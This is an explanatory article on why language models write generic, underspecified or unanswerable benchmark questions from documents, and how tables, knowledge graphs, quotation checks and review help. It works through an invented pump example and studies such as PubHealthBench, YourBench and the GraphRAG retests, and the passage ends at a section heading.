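# Why language models write generic or ambiguous benchmark questions from documents, and how structured data helps

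## What a benchmark question needs, and why prose often does not supply it

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that developers use to measure and compare AI systems. In a question-answering benchmark, each question has a gold answer, which is the answer the benchmark counts as correct. A system scores a point if its own answer agrees with the gold answer. Developers rely on such benchmarks to test retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds passages or facts and a language model answers from them. A company that builds a RAG system on its own manuals needs questions about those manuals, which public benchmarks rarely contain.

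Writing the questions by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often give the documents to a large language model and ask it to write both the questions and the gold answers. This is quick, but many of the questions are too general, have several correct answers, or need facts that the documents do not contain. Some methods start instead from structured data, meaning explicit records or relations, and derive the question, the answer or both from it. How much that helps depends on which fault a question has and on how it is worded, since a question based on a correct record can still be badly worded.

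Marking is usually automated too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an automated evaluation as one that scores items without direct human judgement of whether each answer is correct. A scoring program may require an exact match with the gold answer, measure how many words the two answers share, or pass both to an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether they agree. None of these methods checks the question. A human examiner who sees an unexpected but correct answer may notice that the question allowed more than one answer, whereas a program that only compares responses with the gold answer records an error. The guidance advises evaluators to compare automatic marks with human ones on a representative sample, and warns that automating can favour what is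 easy for a machine to score over what the evaluator wanted to measure.

### Three faults

For example, a hypothetical plant has four pumps, and its database records how many times each pump's seal failed in 2025.

| Pump (invented data) | Seal failures in 2025 |
|---|---|
| P-1 | 2 |
| P-2 | 5 |
| P-3 | 5 |
| P-4 | 1 |

The plant also keeps a written maintenance report, in which an engineer says only that P-2 "failed repeatedly". A developer gives the report to a language model and asks it to write test questions.

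The model might write, *What makes pump seals fail?* This question is generic, meaning it is so broad that a person could ask it, and often answer it, without the source. Any textbook on pumps covers dry running, dirt and misalignment. A system could answer well without opening the plant's files, so the question doesn't test whether the system found and used them.

*Which pump failed repeatedly?* looks more specific but is underspecified, meaning that its wording leaves open a choice that changes the answer. The wording and the data therefore do not determine one answer or one complete set of answers. If "repeatedly" means at least twice, P-1, P-2 and P-3 all qualify. If it means at least three times, only P-2 and P-3 do. The question also leaves open the period and the kind of failure. A model working from the report would record P-2 as the gold answer, but P-2 and P-3 failed equally often,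 so no threshold yields P-2 alone, and a system that reads the database correctly will be marked wrong.

The question *What replacement interval does the maker recommend for the seals?* is specific, and the maker's manual presumably gives a single figure, but neither the table nor the report contains it. A system that answers correctly must have found the figure elsewhere, while one that correctly replies that the data do not include it may well be marked wrong. The gold answer is also suspect, because the model that wrote it had no source for it.

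All three faults lie in the question or in its relation to the data. A sound question can still have a wrong gold answer or a scoring program that rejects correct answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), which searches existing benchmarks for invalid items, also distinguishes ambiguous questions from incorrect answer keys and from grading issues.

Developers can screen for generic questions mechanically by checking whether a model can answer them without the source. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define two measures for this in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*. Leakage error is the accuracy of a model that sees only the question. Answerability accuracy is the accuracy of a model given the right documents, minus the leakage error, so it measures how much the documents contribute. In one experiment, a model wrote new questions,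 contexts and answers patterned on existing benchmark items, with an explicit instruction that the questions must require the context. Three strong models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still answered between 18% and 53% of the questions correctly without the context. These rates were mostly lower than the 31% to 82% on the original benchmarks, but the instruction did not fully prevent leakage.

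The test also catches questions that are not generic. A question about the year of a famous treaty is specific, but a model may have memorized the date. A high leakage error therefore shows that a question is no use for testing retrieval, without showing whether the question is generic or the model had memorized the answer.

### The answer-set condition

The demand for a determinate answer has a compact formal statement. Let C(q) be the set of constraints that a question q states, and let v stand for any candidate answer in the data. The answer set is then

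A(q) = {v : v satisfies C(q)}

and a question meant to have a single answer needs |A(q)| = 1, where the bars denote the number of members. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BMGQ*, a method for generating hard research questions, state the condition in essentially this form.

Only P-4 correctly answers the question "Which pump had exactly one seal failure in 2025?", so |A(q)| = 1. Changing "one" to "five" makes the set {P-2, P-3}, so a gold answer of "P-2" is wrong because it omits P-3. The question is still usable if it asks for all such pumps and the gold answer lists both. Changing the number to six makes the set empty, so the question has a false premise. A single-answer question must have |A(q)| = 1, but this isn't enough to make it a good question, since "What is the capital of France?" meets the condition and can be answered without a source.

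A benchmark question also needs constraints that every reader interprets the same way. In "Which pump failed repeatedly?", the meaning of "repeatedly" depends on the reader, and each reading gives a different set of answers. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) uses this distinction to classify questions. A closed question has a finite set of valid answers and an open question has an unbounded range, but both count as unambiguous as long as their answers are compatible. An ambiguous question has several interpretations whose answers conflict. By that standard, "What makes pump seals fail?" is open and unambiguous, but it is a poor benchmark question because no gold answer can list everything a system might correctly offer.

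In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) sort the ways wording can leave constraints unfixed into four types. A question may lack a necessary component, as when someone asks for "the capital" without naming a country. It may use a name that refers to more than one thing, as "the Giants" can mean a football team or a baseball team. It may leave the perspective or level of detail open, or it may leave the standard open, as with the "best" smartwatch. The question in their title, from the widely used Natural Questions dataset, has several of these gaps because it does not specify the championship, the year or the measure of wealth. The gold answer is Manchester City, but GPT-4o's answer, Leicester City, is hard to call a plain mistake.

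Huang and colleagues' classifier labelled 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a quiz collection, as underspecified, and 53% of those in FRAMES, a harder benchmark. They then had a model rewrite the underspecified questions without changing the gold answers, and scores mostly rose. GPT-4o's score rose from 37.0% to 57.3% on the Natural Questions items. The classifier reached only 77% accuracy on expert-checked labels, so the shares of underspecified questions are approximate, and the rewriting model could see the gold answers, so the score gain is an upper bound. Still, people wrote the TriviaQA questions, so underspecification is not limited to machine-written tests.

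### Tables, triples and queries

In a table, each row is a record and each column an attribute, so the fact that P-2 had five seal failures in 2025 occupies one fixed cell. A knowledge graph stores the same fact as a triple (subject, relation, object), for instance (P-2, seal failures in 2025, 5). *IRB* (2026), which describes a method for generating factual benchmarks, calls these parts head, relation and tail. Triples are connected when they share an entity. If the invented plant's graph also held (P-2, located in, Hall B) and (Hall B, managed by, Ines Roth), answering "Who manages the hall where P-2 is located?" would take two steps, or hops. A small connected part of a graph, such as those two triples, is called a subgraph.

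A query is a precise request to such a store. In SQL, the language of relational databases, the query `SELECT pump FROM seal_failures WHERE failures = 1` returns P-4. SPARQL queries knowledge graphs by matching a pattern of triples that has a blank in it. A query in effect expresses C(q) in a form from which a computer can work out A(q), which is the main advantage of structured sources for writing questions. The computer checks every row and returns all that qualify, including those the question's author had not thought of. If the table is incomplete, however, there may be other correct answers even when no other row qualifies. A query for the maker's replacement interval would fail immediately because no column holds one.

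A structured source does not guarantee a well-specified question either. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) audited two datasets of questions about images whose answers come from a knowledge base, and found that 59% of the questions in one and 47% in the other were ambiguous. A typical question asks how big a plant can become without specifying height or diameter. The paper attributes the ambiguity mainly to question templates and to the automatic conversion of graph facts into questions, which dropped key qualifiers.

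### Three senses of "deterministic"

Papers on benchmark construction often describe their answers, queries or scoring as deterministic. The word refers to three different properties, and a benchmark can have one without the others.

"Deterministic" can also mean that the question and the data fix the answer, which is the answer-set condition again. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) uses "deterministic answers" for the output of a procedure that designs a sequence of operations over a document collection, runs it, and only then writes the question. This is answer-first generation. The computed answer is determinate only if the question includes every condition used in the computation.

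A query can be called deterministic because it returns the same result each time it runs on the same data. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) contrasts a language model that must scan many documents to count a machine's recorded events with a one-line graph query that "executes deterministically". The example unintentionally shows that a repeatable result can still be the wrong one. The question is how many events one piece of equipment had in 2019, but the query printed beside it filters on the equipment number and not on the year. Unless the database covers only 2019, the query will consistently return the equipment's event count for all the years in the database.

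It can also mean that the same answer always gets the same mark. Exact matching ensures this, even when the mark is unfair, as when "5" is marked wrong because the gold answer is "five". LLM judges often give the same answer different marks. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often judges changed their verdicts over repeated trials. With the usual randomness in the model's output, the rates were 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. With that randomness turned off, they fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, though GPT-4.1-mini still flipped half the time on one of the 29 questions. The paper suggests that small numerical variations in how the provider's servers run the model may be the cause.

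The pump question shows that a question can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose its author privately decides that "repeatedly" means at least three times, writes a query to match, and scores answers by exact comparison with the result. The query returns P-2 and P-3 on every run, and the same answer always gets the same score. The question still has no determinate answer, because readers cannot know the threshold.

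### Why a model that reads prose writes such questions

Researchers have proposed several causes but have directly tested only one, which is that some pipelines give the model a summary of the document collection instead of the documents. A model that sees only an overview tends to ask about the overview. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared questions written from summaries with questions written from sampled graph facts and the related source text. Readers rated the summary-based questions 3.40 out of 5 for specificity and 2.92 for whether the text could answer them, while the other questions scored 4.40 on both. Some of the summary-based questions about a Harry Potter novel had little to do with its story. Because the higher-rated questions drew on both the graph and the detailed text, the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't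 show how much the graph contributed.

Models still write some vague questions when they can see the full document rather than an overview. In *SocraticKG*, Choi, Jeon and colleagues (2026) had models turn whole articles into question-answer pairs, guided by who, what, when, where, why and how, as a step towards extracting triples. They traced the pairs that failed to supply useful material almost exclusively to vague "What" questions. One generic question asked, "What new challenges have emerged with recent military technology advancements?" The answer named drones and AI but no challenge. Another asked what an essay was exploring, and the answer restated the essay's introduction. A third asked about the risk that gene manipulation poses to individual rights. Its answer, about informed decisions, was true but left out discrimination on genetic traits, a danger the source text also discusses,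 so the question has at least two correct answers.

This analysis gives examples but no counts. "What" was also the most frequent type of question, so "What" questions would account for many of the failures even if they failed no more often than "Who" or "When" questions. The prompt's instruction to produce as many meaningful pairs as possible may also encourage shallow ones. Choi and colleagues judged the pairs as raw material for a knowledge graph, which is a different standard from a benchmark's.

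Counts from one study seem at first to contradict them. In *Can LLMs Design Good Questions Based on Context?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each write four self-contained short-answer questions for each of 256 Wikipedia passages. They sorted each model's 1,024 questions by type and compared them with two human-written sets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Questions about a specific fact or figure were about twice as common among the models' questions as among the human-written ones.

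| Share of questions (%) | TriviaQA (human) | HotpotQA (human) | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific fact or figure | 10.5 | 9.5 | 18.7 | 24.1 |
| All five fact-checking types together | 95.7 | 81.2 | 38.7 | 58.0 |
| Description or characterisation | 3.0 | 1.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |

"Specific fact or figure" is only one of five question types that check a fact. The others ask for a person or source, a place, a category or a piece of general knowledge. Across all five types, the models asked for facts much less often than people did, and requests for description made up much of the difference. Even after Zhang and colleagues shortened the answers as far as they could without lowering their quality rating, the answers to Llama's questions averaged about 20 words and those to GPT-4o's nearly 8, compared with about 2 for the human gold answers. A scoring program can match a two-word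 answer far more easily than a twenty-word description.

The two studies are compatible, because a "What" question can ask for a voltage as easily as for a theme. Given a passage, models ask about specific facts, but they also write many questions that leave unclear what a complete answer should include. The instructions also matter. Zhang and colleagues adopted their careful prompt because a plain request often produced questions that lacked standard answers or assumed the reader had the passage. Even with the careful prompt, only about a quarter of the questions needed the passage for a proper answer. Both models are old, and the human-written sets are a quiz collection and a set of deliberately multi-step questions, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models or other kinds of human writer.

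Another proposed cause is that a passage can support an answer but seldom rules out the alternatives. The engineer's remark about P-2 is true, but it leaves out P-3, which failed just as often. To show that an answer is the only correct one, someone has to check every candidate, and a complete table lists them all, while a passage rarely does.

There is good evidence that a question with one supported answer often has others. *A2Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) had five models with search tools attempt existing questions many times, collected the answers that differed from the gold answer, and kept those that a panel of other models judged the retrieved evidence to support. It reports that 27.6% of the training questions in MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require combining several facts, have more than one valid answer. The study did not vary what a question writer could see,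 so it is still an inference, though a fairly safe one, that language models write such questions because they have a narrow view of the evidence.

The last candidate explanation is that a model fills gaps in the source from its training. This fits the replacement-interval question well, because training text presumably includes many manuals that recommend an interval, so a model may write a question about one whether or not the plant's documents contain it. The evidence is thin, and some of it points the other way. Choi and colleagues found very few invented facts in their question-answer pairs, at least when the model had the whole document and a prompt that forbade anything the document did not state. Liu and colleagues provide some support, observing that a model writing freely tends to reuse well-known entities. But that model wrote the context as well as the question, so there was no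 document whose gaps it could fill. A direct test would delete a known fact from a document and count how often a model still writes questions about it.

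## Questions about a novel, written from summaries and from a knowledge graph

Zeng and colleagues compared summary-based questions with graph-based ones because they doubted the tests researchers were using for GraphRAG, a family of RAG systems. In these systems, a language model extracts a knowledge graph from the documents in advance. When someone asks a question, the system searches the graph, often together with the text. GraphRAG developers mainly promise better answers to questions that draw on a whole collection of documents. Most public benchmarks test the retrieval of single facts, so the developers had a model write the questions they needed.

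### Writing questions from a description

*From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) introduced Microsoft's GraphRAG and the usual way of writing questions for it. A model writes the questions from a short description of the collection, without access to the documents. It invents five likely users, gives each user five tasks and writes five questions for each task, for a total of 125. For a collection of podcast transcripts, one invented user was a technology journalist who wanted to know how industry leaders view regulation. One of the questions for this user was "How do guests perceive the impact of privacy laws on technology development?"

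Edge and colleagues wanted broad questions. Their instructions exclude questions that need only a specific low-level fact, since ordinary retrieval already handles those, and they withheld the documents from the question writer to keep the test fair. They had no gold answers, so an LLM judge compared two systems' answers to the same question and picked the better one on criteria such as comprehensiveness and diversity. The podcast question is broad, but nobody could answer it properly without the transcripts. The procedure doesn't guarantee that a question will need the documents, because a model that has seen only a description can't check what they contain.

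*LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2024) used the same scheme to test a rival system on sets of university textbooks, and built the dataset description from the documents themselves. According to Zeng and colleagues, a program extracts the beginning and end of each document, on the assumption that the beginning introduces the topic and the end sums it up. It joins the two pieces into a summary, then combines the summaries into a description of the dataset. A model receives this description and a request for users, tasks and questions. Zeng and colleagues attribute the extraction step also to Edge and colleagues, whose paper mentions only a short description. *ReTAG* (2025) instead took the description from the publication or website that accompanied each collection.

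A description made this way covers very little of the text. Guo and colleagues' Agriculture collection has 12 documents and about two million tokens (words or pieces of words). Taking a thousand tokens from each end of every document would give 24,000, or 1.2% of the total. The code printed in LightRAG's *Evaluation Result Reproduce* takes even less. It skips the first thousand tokens of a document, keeps the next thousand, and should then add a thousand from near the end. But a minus sign seems to be missing, so the second piece is empty for any document longer than about 3,000 tokens.

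Zeng and colleagues applied the summary-based method to *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. One question was "What quantitative methods can predict box office success from dataset analysis?" The novel contains no box office figures, and a statistics textbook would answer the question better. Another question asked for a comparison of J.K. Rowling's style with Rick Riordan's, but the dataset includes no books by Riordan. A third asked which therapies help children who, like Harry, face rejection by their family. It mentions Harry, but a system could answer it from general knowledge of psychology. The fourth asked how a storyteller could visualise Mr Dursley's thoughts, which every storyteller could answer differently.

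Zeng and colleagues blame the summaries, which leave out the details a specific question would need. The subjects of the questions support this explanation. They report that 53.3% of the summary-based questions concentrated on minor characters from the opening of the book, such as Mr Dursley, Harry's uncle. If they ran LightRAG's code unchanged on the novel as a single document, the model received only about two pages of the first chapter, which would explain the concentration very well.

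The summary is probably only part of the explanation. The four questions read as if a data analyst, a literary critic, a therapist and a film-maker had asked them, and a model that had read the entire novel might still write such questions if first told to imagine who would use the dataset and for what. No extract from the novel would have suggested box office receipts, for example, but an imagined user might have. Zeng and colleagues changed the prompt and the source material together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two changes.

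### Writing questions from a piece of the graph

In the replacement method, a program splits the documents into short passages, and a model extracts the entities and relations from each one. The program then prompts the model again to look for entities it missed. It merges duplicates, attaches a description to each entity and relation, and links each one to its source passage.

The program then samples the graph at one of three levels. For a node-level question, it picks a random entity, such as Hagrid, and the model writes a question about it. For an edge-level question, it picks a relation, such as (Hagrid, delivers letter to, Harry), and the model writes a question that requires some inference about it. In both cases, Zeng and colleagues also included the original passage in the prompt so that an error in the graph would not necessarily become an error in the question. This was a sensible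 precaution because a language model had built the graph from the same prose.

A subgraph-level question starts with a random walk. The program picks an entity and repeatedly moves along a random relation to a neighbour, building a connected piece of the graph that must contain at least 50 different hops. If the piece is too small, the program starts again. A piece this size links to many passages, so the model first summarises them, and the question writer receives the subgraph and the summary. This level of the new method therefore also relies on summaries, but they cover a selected part of the book in full, which Zeng and colleagues expect to make them more accurate than a summary of the whole dataset.

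This is a weak form of structured grounding. The graph determines what the question is about, but no query computes an answer, and the method produces no gold answers. The method can therefore make questions more specific without ensuring that they have definite answers.

### Entities, retrieval and readers

Zeng and colleagues generated 150 questions with each method and compared them in three ways. First, they had a model list the story entities in each set. The summary-based questions mentioned 11 distinct entities, while the graph-based questions mentioned 64 and put more emphasis on Harry, Ron and Hermione. The wider coverage is useful, but it is almost inevitable when sampling at random from a graph of the whole book. A program that picked passages at random would presumably also have reached well beyond the first chapter.

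They then used FastGraphRAG, the system that did best in their later tests, to retrieve material for every question, and had GPT-4o-mini rate its relevance from 0 to 5. More than half of the summary-based questions scored 0 or 1. This suggests that the book contains little relevant material, although a low score can also mean that the search failed to find it. FastGraphRAG searches a knowledge graph, so the test may favour questions written from a graph's entities and relations.

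The most direct evidence comes from 40 readers aged 20 to 28, recruited from academic institutions, who already knew the outline of the story. Each read a short plot summary and rated 30 questions in random order on a five-point scale. Fifteen questions were written from summaries, and the graph method produced the other fifteen, five at each of its levels.

| Average rating out of 5 | Summary-based | Graph-based |
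|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility: grammar and clarity | 3.56 | 4.45 |
| Specificity: clear scope, target and requirements | 3.40 | 4.40 |
| Answerability: the source text alone is enough | 2.92 | 4.40 |

The largest gap is in answerability, which would be expected if the older method often produces questions that require missing knowledge. An average of 2.92 is close to the middle of the scale, so the summary-based set presumably also contained reasonable questions, and the four published examples may be among the worst. The gap in comprehensibility is harder to explain, because the box office question is grammatical and language models wrote both sets. Readers may have given lower marks on every scale to questions they found pointless.

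If all 40 readers saw the same 30 questions, as the description suggests, the result is also based on only 15 questions from each method. The readers judged answerability from memory and a plot summary, which works for a question about box office receipts but less well for one about a minor detail in a late chapter. Zeng and colleagues report the ratings only for all three levels together, so it is impossible to tell whether the subgraph questions, which were written partly from summaries, scored lower than the others.

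None of the scales measures whether a question has exactly one correct answer. Suppose the program samples the relation (Hermione, helps, Harry) and the model writes, "Which friend helps Harry reach the Stone?" A reader could give this question full marks on all three scales, because it is clear, has an obvious target and needs nothing beyond the book. But Ron also helps Harry, so recording "Hermione" as the gold answer would repeat the mistake about pump P-2. A query for every friend who helps Harry might reveal the problem if the model had extracted both relations, but the method includes no such query.

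The answers to subgraph questions are even less determinate, because Zeng and colleagues designed the questions to be broad and to require an understanding of many connected entities. Such questions are a legitimate test, but they require a language model to judge the answers, as in the older method.

### How much of the improvement comes from the graph

The graph-based questions also drew on detailed text, so a fair test of the graph would add a set of questions written only from randomly chosen passages. Zeng and colleagues did not include such a set, but a later study of a different kind of question did.

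In *KNIGHT*, Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write multiple-choice questions on history, biology and mathematics at two levels of difficulty. Depending on the version, the model received no source, passages from Wikipedia, or passages plus a knowledge graph extracted from retrieved text. In two further versions, a second step discarded questions that the same model judged faulty. Experts who did not know which version they were reading checked 100 questions per version for each of the six combinations of subject and difficulty.

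| Average flags per 100 questions | Answer not supported by the evidence | Not exactly one correct option |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 23.0 | 13.2 |
| Passages | 10.2 | 5.0 |
| Passages and graph | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| Passages and check | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| Passages, graph and check | 5.2 | 2.0 |

Most of the improvement came with the passages. Adding the graph reduced unsupported answers a little further, but some of that reduction may be an artefact, because the experts judged each version against the evidence the model had received, and the graph version had more evidence. The graph reduced the number of questions with no correct option, or more than one, only when the checking step was also in place. The graph and the check together did better than either alone, so the graph did contribute. Adding the graph without the check also raised the experts' off-topic flags from an average of about 5 per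 set to about 26. These flags were most frequent at the harder level, where the questions follow longer chains of relations away from the topic.

These figures do not apply directly to questions about a novel. A multiple-choice question also needs only one correct option out of four, which is much easier to achieve than only one correct answer in all the data. Still, the figures suggest that access to the text explains much of what Zeng and colleagues' readers noticed.

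A newer tool from the GraphRAG team provides similar evidence. Microsoft's *BenchmarkQED* announcement says the tool still writes some questions from invented users and tasks, but writes others from sampled text. One question written from news articles is "Why are junior doctors in South Korea striking in February 2024?" It names a group, a place and a month, and the documented procedure for writing it does not use a graph. According to Microsoft's *Welcome to BenchmarkQED*, the tool can also generate checkable factual statements for testing answers, but only for questions written from text. It does not produce gold answers for either kind of question.

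### LightRAG's lost lead

Zeng and colleagues used their new questions to retest three GraphRAG systems against plain retrieval, which finds the passages most similar to the question. Guo and colleagues had reported that a judge preferred answers from LightRAG, one of the three systems, to those of plain retrieval on 66.70% of questions about the Agriculture collection. In the retest, that fell to 39.06%, which put plain retrieval ahead. LightRAG's win rate against Microsoft's GraphRAG also fell, from 56.38% to 32.33%.

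The retest changed the rules for judging as well as the questions, so the vagueness of the old questions may not be the only reason LightRAG had looked good.

| | Guo and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 125 about the whole collection | 50 each on nodes, edges and subgraphs |
| Criteria | Comprehensiveness, diversity, empowerment | Comprehensiveness, relevance, empowerment, directness |
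| Verdict | The judge must pick a winner | The judge gives scores, and equal totals are a tie |
| Answer length | As the systems wrote them | Matched, normally to within 10 words |
| Order of the two answers | Alternated | Both orders, with scores averaged |
| LightRAG's win rate over plain retrieval | 66.70% | 39.06% |

Ties alone make the fall look larger than it is. Two equal systems each win about 50% of the time when the judge must pick a winner, but both can win less than half when ties are allowed. In most of Zeng and colleagues' comparisons, more than 20% of the questions ended in a tie. If exactly 20% did so here, plain retrieval won about 41% and LightRAG about 39%. Counting each tie as half a win, as *BenchmarkQED* does, would then put LightRAG at about 49%. That is still a large drop from 66.70%, but much smaller than the drop between the two published figures.

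The new criteria were also less favorable to LightRAG. Zeng and colleagues replaced diversity with relevance. Diversity had been LightRAG's best criterion on the Agriculture collection, with a win rate of 75.91% over plain retrieval. They also scored directness, on which Edge and colleagues had found plain retrieval strongest in every comparison.

The judges' biases alone were large enough to have produced LightRAG's original lead. Zeng and colleagues ran LightRAG twice on the same questions and had GPT-4o-mini compare the two sets of answers under the old rules. The sets should have roughly tied, but the one with longer answers, which they also placed first, won 90% of the time. Four other judge models made the same kind of mistake. In a separate test that removed the effect of order, a difference of only 25 tokens between answers averaging about 200 produced a gap of more than 50 percentage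 points. LightRAG usually writes longer answers than plain retrieval, so Zeng and colleagues attribute its original lead mainly to length and order. They say that LightRAG's answers always came first, whereas Guo and colleagues write that they alternated the order, but length could have favoured LightRAG in either case.

Because of the correction for length, the judge compares answers that at least one system would not normally have given. The system with the shorter answer must rewrite it to a target length, and if the lengths still differ, a model pads it without changing the meaning. Zeng and colleagues discarded the 15% of pairs that they could not match in length.

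The change of questions probably mattered too. Two thirds of the new ones concern a single entity or relation, and Zeng and colleagues found that plain retrieval did much better on these than on subgraph questions. In Microsoft's tests with *BenchmarkQED*, competing systems similarly did relatively better on the kind of question their designers had in mind. Replacing 125 questions about a whole collection with questions mostly about details would therefore help plain retrieval even if every question in both sets were well formed.

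Separating these effects would require judging both the old and the new questions under both the old and the new rules. Zeng and colleagues report results for the new questions under the new rules and compare them with Guo and colleagues' published figures. Later papers have not settled on one procedure. *NGM-RAG* (2026) still reports win rates on the Agriculture collection for comprehensiveness, diversity, empowerment and directness, while *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) shows the judge each pair in both orders and counts inconsistent verdicts as ties.

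## Questions written from passages and then checked

Amanlou and colleagues got most of their improvement from using passages and a checking step. Other projects have taken that approach much further without a knowledge graph or a database. In the best documented of these, researchers at the UK Health Security Agency turned government guidance into more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions and reviewed about a tenth of that number by hand.

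### Multiple-choice questions from health guidance

*Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) describes PubHealthBench, which tests how much language models know about UK public health guidance. The researchers collected 1,150 documents from the government's website and split them at their headings into 20,488 chunks. Each chunk kept the headings above it so that its subject stayed clear. A model then removed chunks that made no health recommendation, and the researchers dropped very long ones, which left 7,946.

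For each of these chunks, Llama 3.3 70B wrote two questions, each with one correct answer and six wrong ones. Its input also included the neighbouring chunks. Before writing a question, it had to list the important points in the chunk, then the context a reader would need, such as the disease, the group of people, the region and the period. The prompt stated that the person answering would not have the text. Listing the context guards against underspecified questions. The chunk alone also had to supply the answer, a rule that guards against absent knowledge.

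An older model, Llama 3 70B, then looked for faults in the 15,666 candidate questions and rejected about 8%. It had rejected 44% of the questions from an early version of the pipeline. In a small test on that early batch, Harris and colleagues estimated that the filter would cut the fault rate from about 16% to about 8%. They found the filter less important later, because a better prompt and a newer question-writing model had already removed many of the faults. After discarding withdrawn guidance and evening out the mix of web pages and PDFs, they had 8,090 questions from 687 documents.

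### Wrong options that are also right

Reviewers checked a random sample of 800 questions and judged 5.5% of them ambiguous or invalid, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1% to 7.3%. In most of the rejected questions, an option marked wrong was as good as the gold answer.

This is a uniqueness fault. If O is the set of seven options, a multiple-choice question needs |A(q) ∩ O| = 1, meaning that exactly one option answers it correctly. The chunk supported the gold answer, but it did not have to rule out the other six options. The prompt also made a second correct option more likely, because the model had to write wrong options that would challenge an expert and build them from the chunk and the guidance around it. Real advice from the next paragraph is convincing as a wrong option, but it may also be correct. The prompt included an instruction to avoid this, and the low fault rate suggests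 that the model usually did.

Harris and colleagues use the fault rate to estimate the best score a model could expect. A perfectly informed model would answer the sound 94.5% correctly. On the rest it would usually face two equally good options and pick the gold answer half the time, so its expected score is

0.945 + 0.055 × 0.5 ≈ 0.97

The 24 tested models averaged 60% on the faulty questions. Random guessing among seven options would give 14%, so the gold answer was evidently still a strong candidate. The ceiling is an expected value, so a model can exceed it. GPT-4.1 matched the gold answer on 79% of the faulty questions, which would put the ceiling at nearly 99%, but the sample contained only about 40 such questions.

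The 5.5% depends on a fairly lenient standard. Reviewers graded each question good, acceptable or invalid, and an acceptable question could lack some context or be somewhat ambiguous as long as the gold answer was the best option. The reviewers also found the judgement difficult. In an earlier trial, two experts agreed on 81% of 150 questions, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.39. In the final review, 650 of the 800 questions had only one reviewer.

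The options can also hide loose wording. One question asks how long heightened surveillance for scabies should last after everyone in an outbreak has completed treatment. The period in the guidance is 12 weeks from the date symptoms began in the last known case, so less than 12 weeks would remain after treatment. If only one option is 12 weeks, a careful reader can still pick the intended answer, but without the options they could reasonably give a different one.

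Harris and colleagues asked the reviewed questions without options and had an LLM judge compare the answers with the guidance. OpenAI's o1 scored 74%, down from 91% with options, and GPT-4.5 scored 59%, down from 92%. They attribute the drop to the loss of hints and to models omitting or contradicting guidance. But the judge also rejected answers that left out a key detail, and it is often unclear from an open question which details are key, so some of the drop may come from the questions.

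GPT-4.5 correctly answered 92.5% of the full PubHealthBench set without seeing any documents. That suits a benchmark meant to test memory, but by Liu and colleagues' leakage measure, its multiple-choice questions would be almost useless for testing retrieval in RAG systems.

### Quotations and topics

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourrier and colleagues, 2025) presents a general tool that builds a benchmark from any collection of documents. A program first converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It starts a new chunk when neighbouring sentences differ too much or the chunk grows too long. It also joins random chunks from the same document to prompt questions that need several parts of the text. The question writer receives the chunk and, as background, a summary of the whole document. In the older tests of GraphRAG, the question writer had only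 a summary.

Several models write questions from the same chunk of text, because different models tend to ask different questions. Each model must support its answers with exact quotations from the chunk. A program finds the part of the chunk most similar to each quotation and scores the match from 0 to 1. It keeps a question only if its quotations' scores average more than 0.85. The program then uses embeddings to group near-duplicate questions and keeps one from each group, giving more weight to questions from larger groups.

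The quotation check catches invented evidence, but it doesn't test whether real quotations support the answer. One question, about a shopkeeper who disarmed a robber in the juice shop next door, asks how his actions affected the community's view of him and its sense of security. The gold answer includes a stronger sense of security, but neither of the two supporting quotations mentions security. One is about how he treats the young women at the shop, and the other is the shop owner's promise to be there for him. Several other answers would also be fair, yet human reviewers rated the question valid.

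Twenty annotators reviewed 2,000 YourBench questions, with three judging each one. They checked whether each question was clear, made sense and could be answered from the supplied text alone, and about 85% passed. Questions written by OpenAI's o3-mini passed 96% of the time but were the least varied, and Shashidhar and colleagues suggest that the model kept to safe, routine questions. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the most varied set, and 81% of its questions passed. DeepSeek V3 did well on both validity and variety, so a developer does not always have to choose between them.

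*Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) uses a simpler method. A model reads one section of a document and lists topics that would make difficult questions for an expert. For each topic, it then writes a question, an answer and an explanation of why the answer is right. Listing topics first keeps it from asking only about the most obvious fact. From a passage on the war between Britain and France in North America, one model asked in which year French ships successfully defended the fortress of Louisbourg. The question describes the event fully enough that only 1757 fits. A passage that states a dated event this clearly can supply a single correct answer about as well as a table can.

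Majurski and Matuszek also generated questions from six textbooks and reviewed 120 of them by hand. They judged 111 to be well formed with a correct answer. One of the failures asked for an equation whose only apparent solution is not allowed. The gold answer was (x − 1)/(x − 1) = 2, but changing the 2 to a 3 also works, so the question has infinitely many correct answers.

Only 104 of the 120 were fully supported by the text. In most of the others, the model had added correct facts that were not in the text, or the question referred to the text and could not stand alone. For example, a chemistry question about melting salt relied on the formula ΔG = ΔH − TΔS, which was missing from the passage. These additions are better evidence than the earlier studies gave that models fill gaps in a source with knowledge from their training. Because the additions were mostly true, they would do little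 harm in a test of general knowledge, but in a RAG test they would penalise a system that used only its documents.

### Why a faulty benchmark can still rank models well

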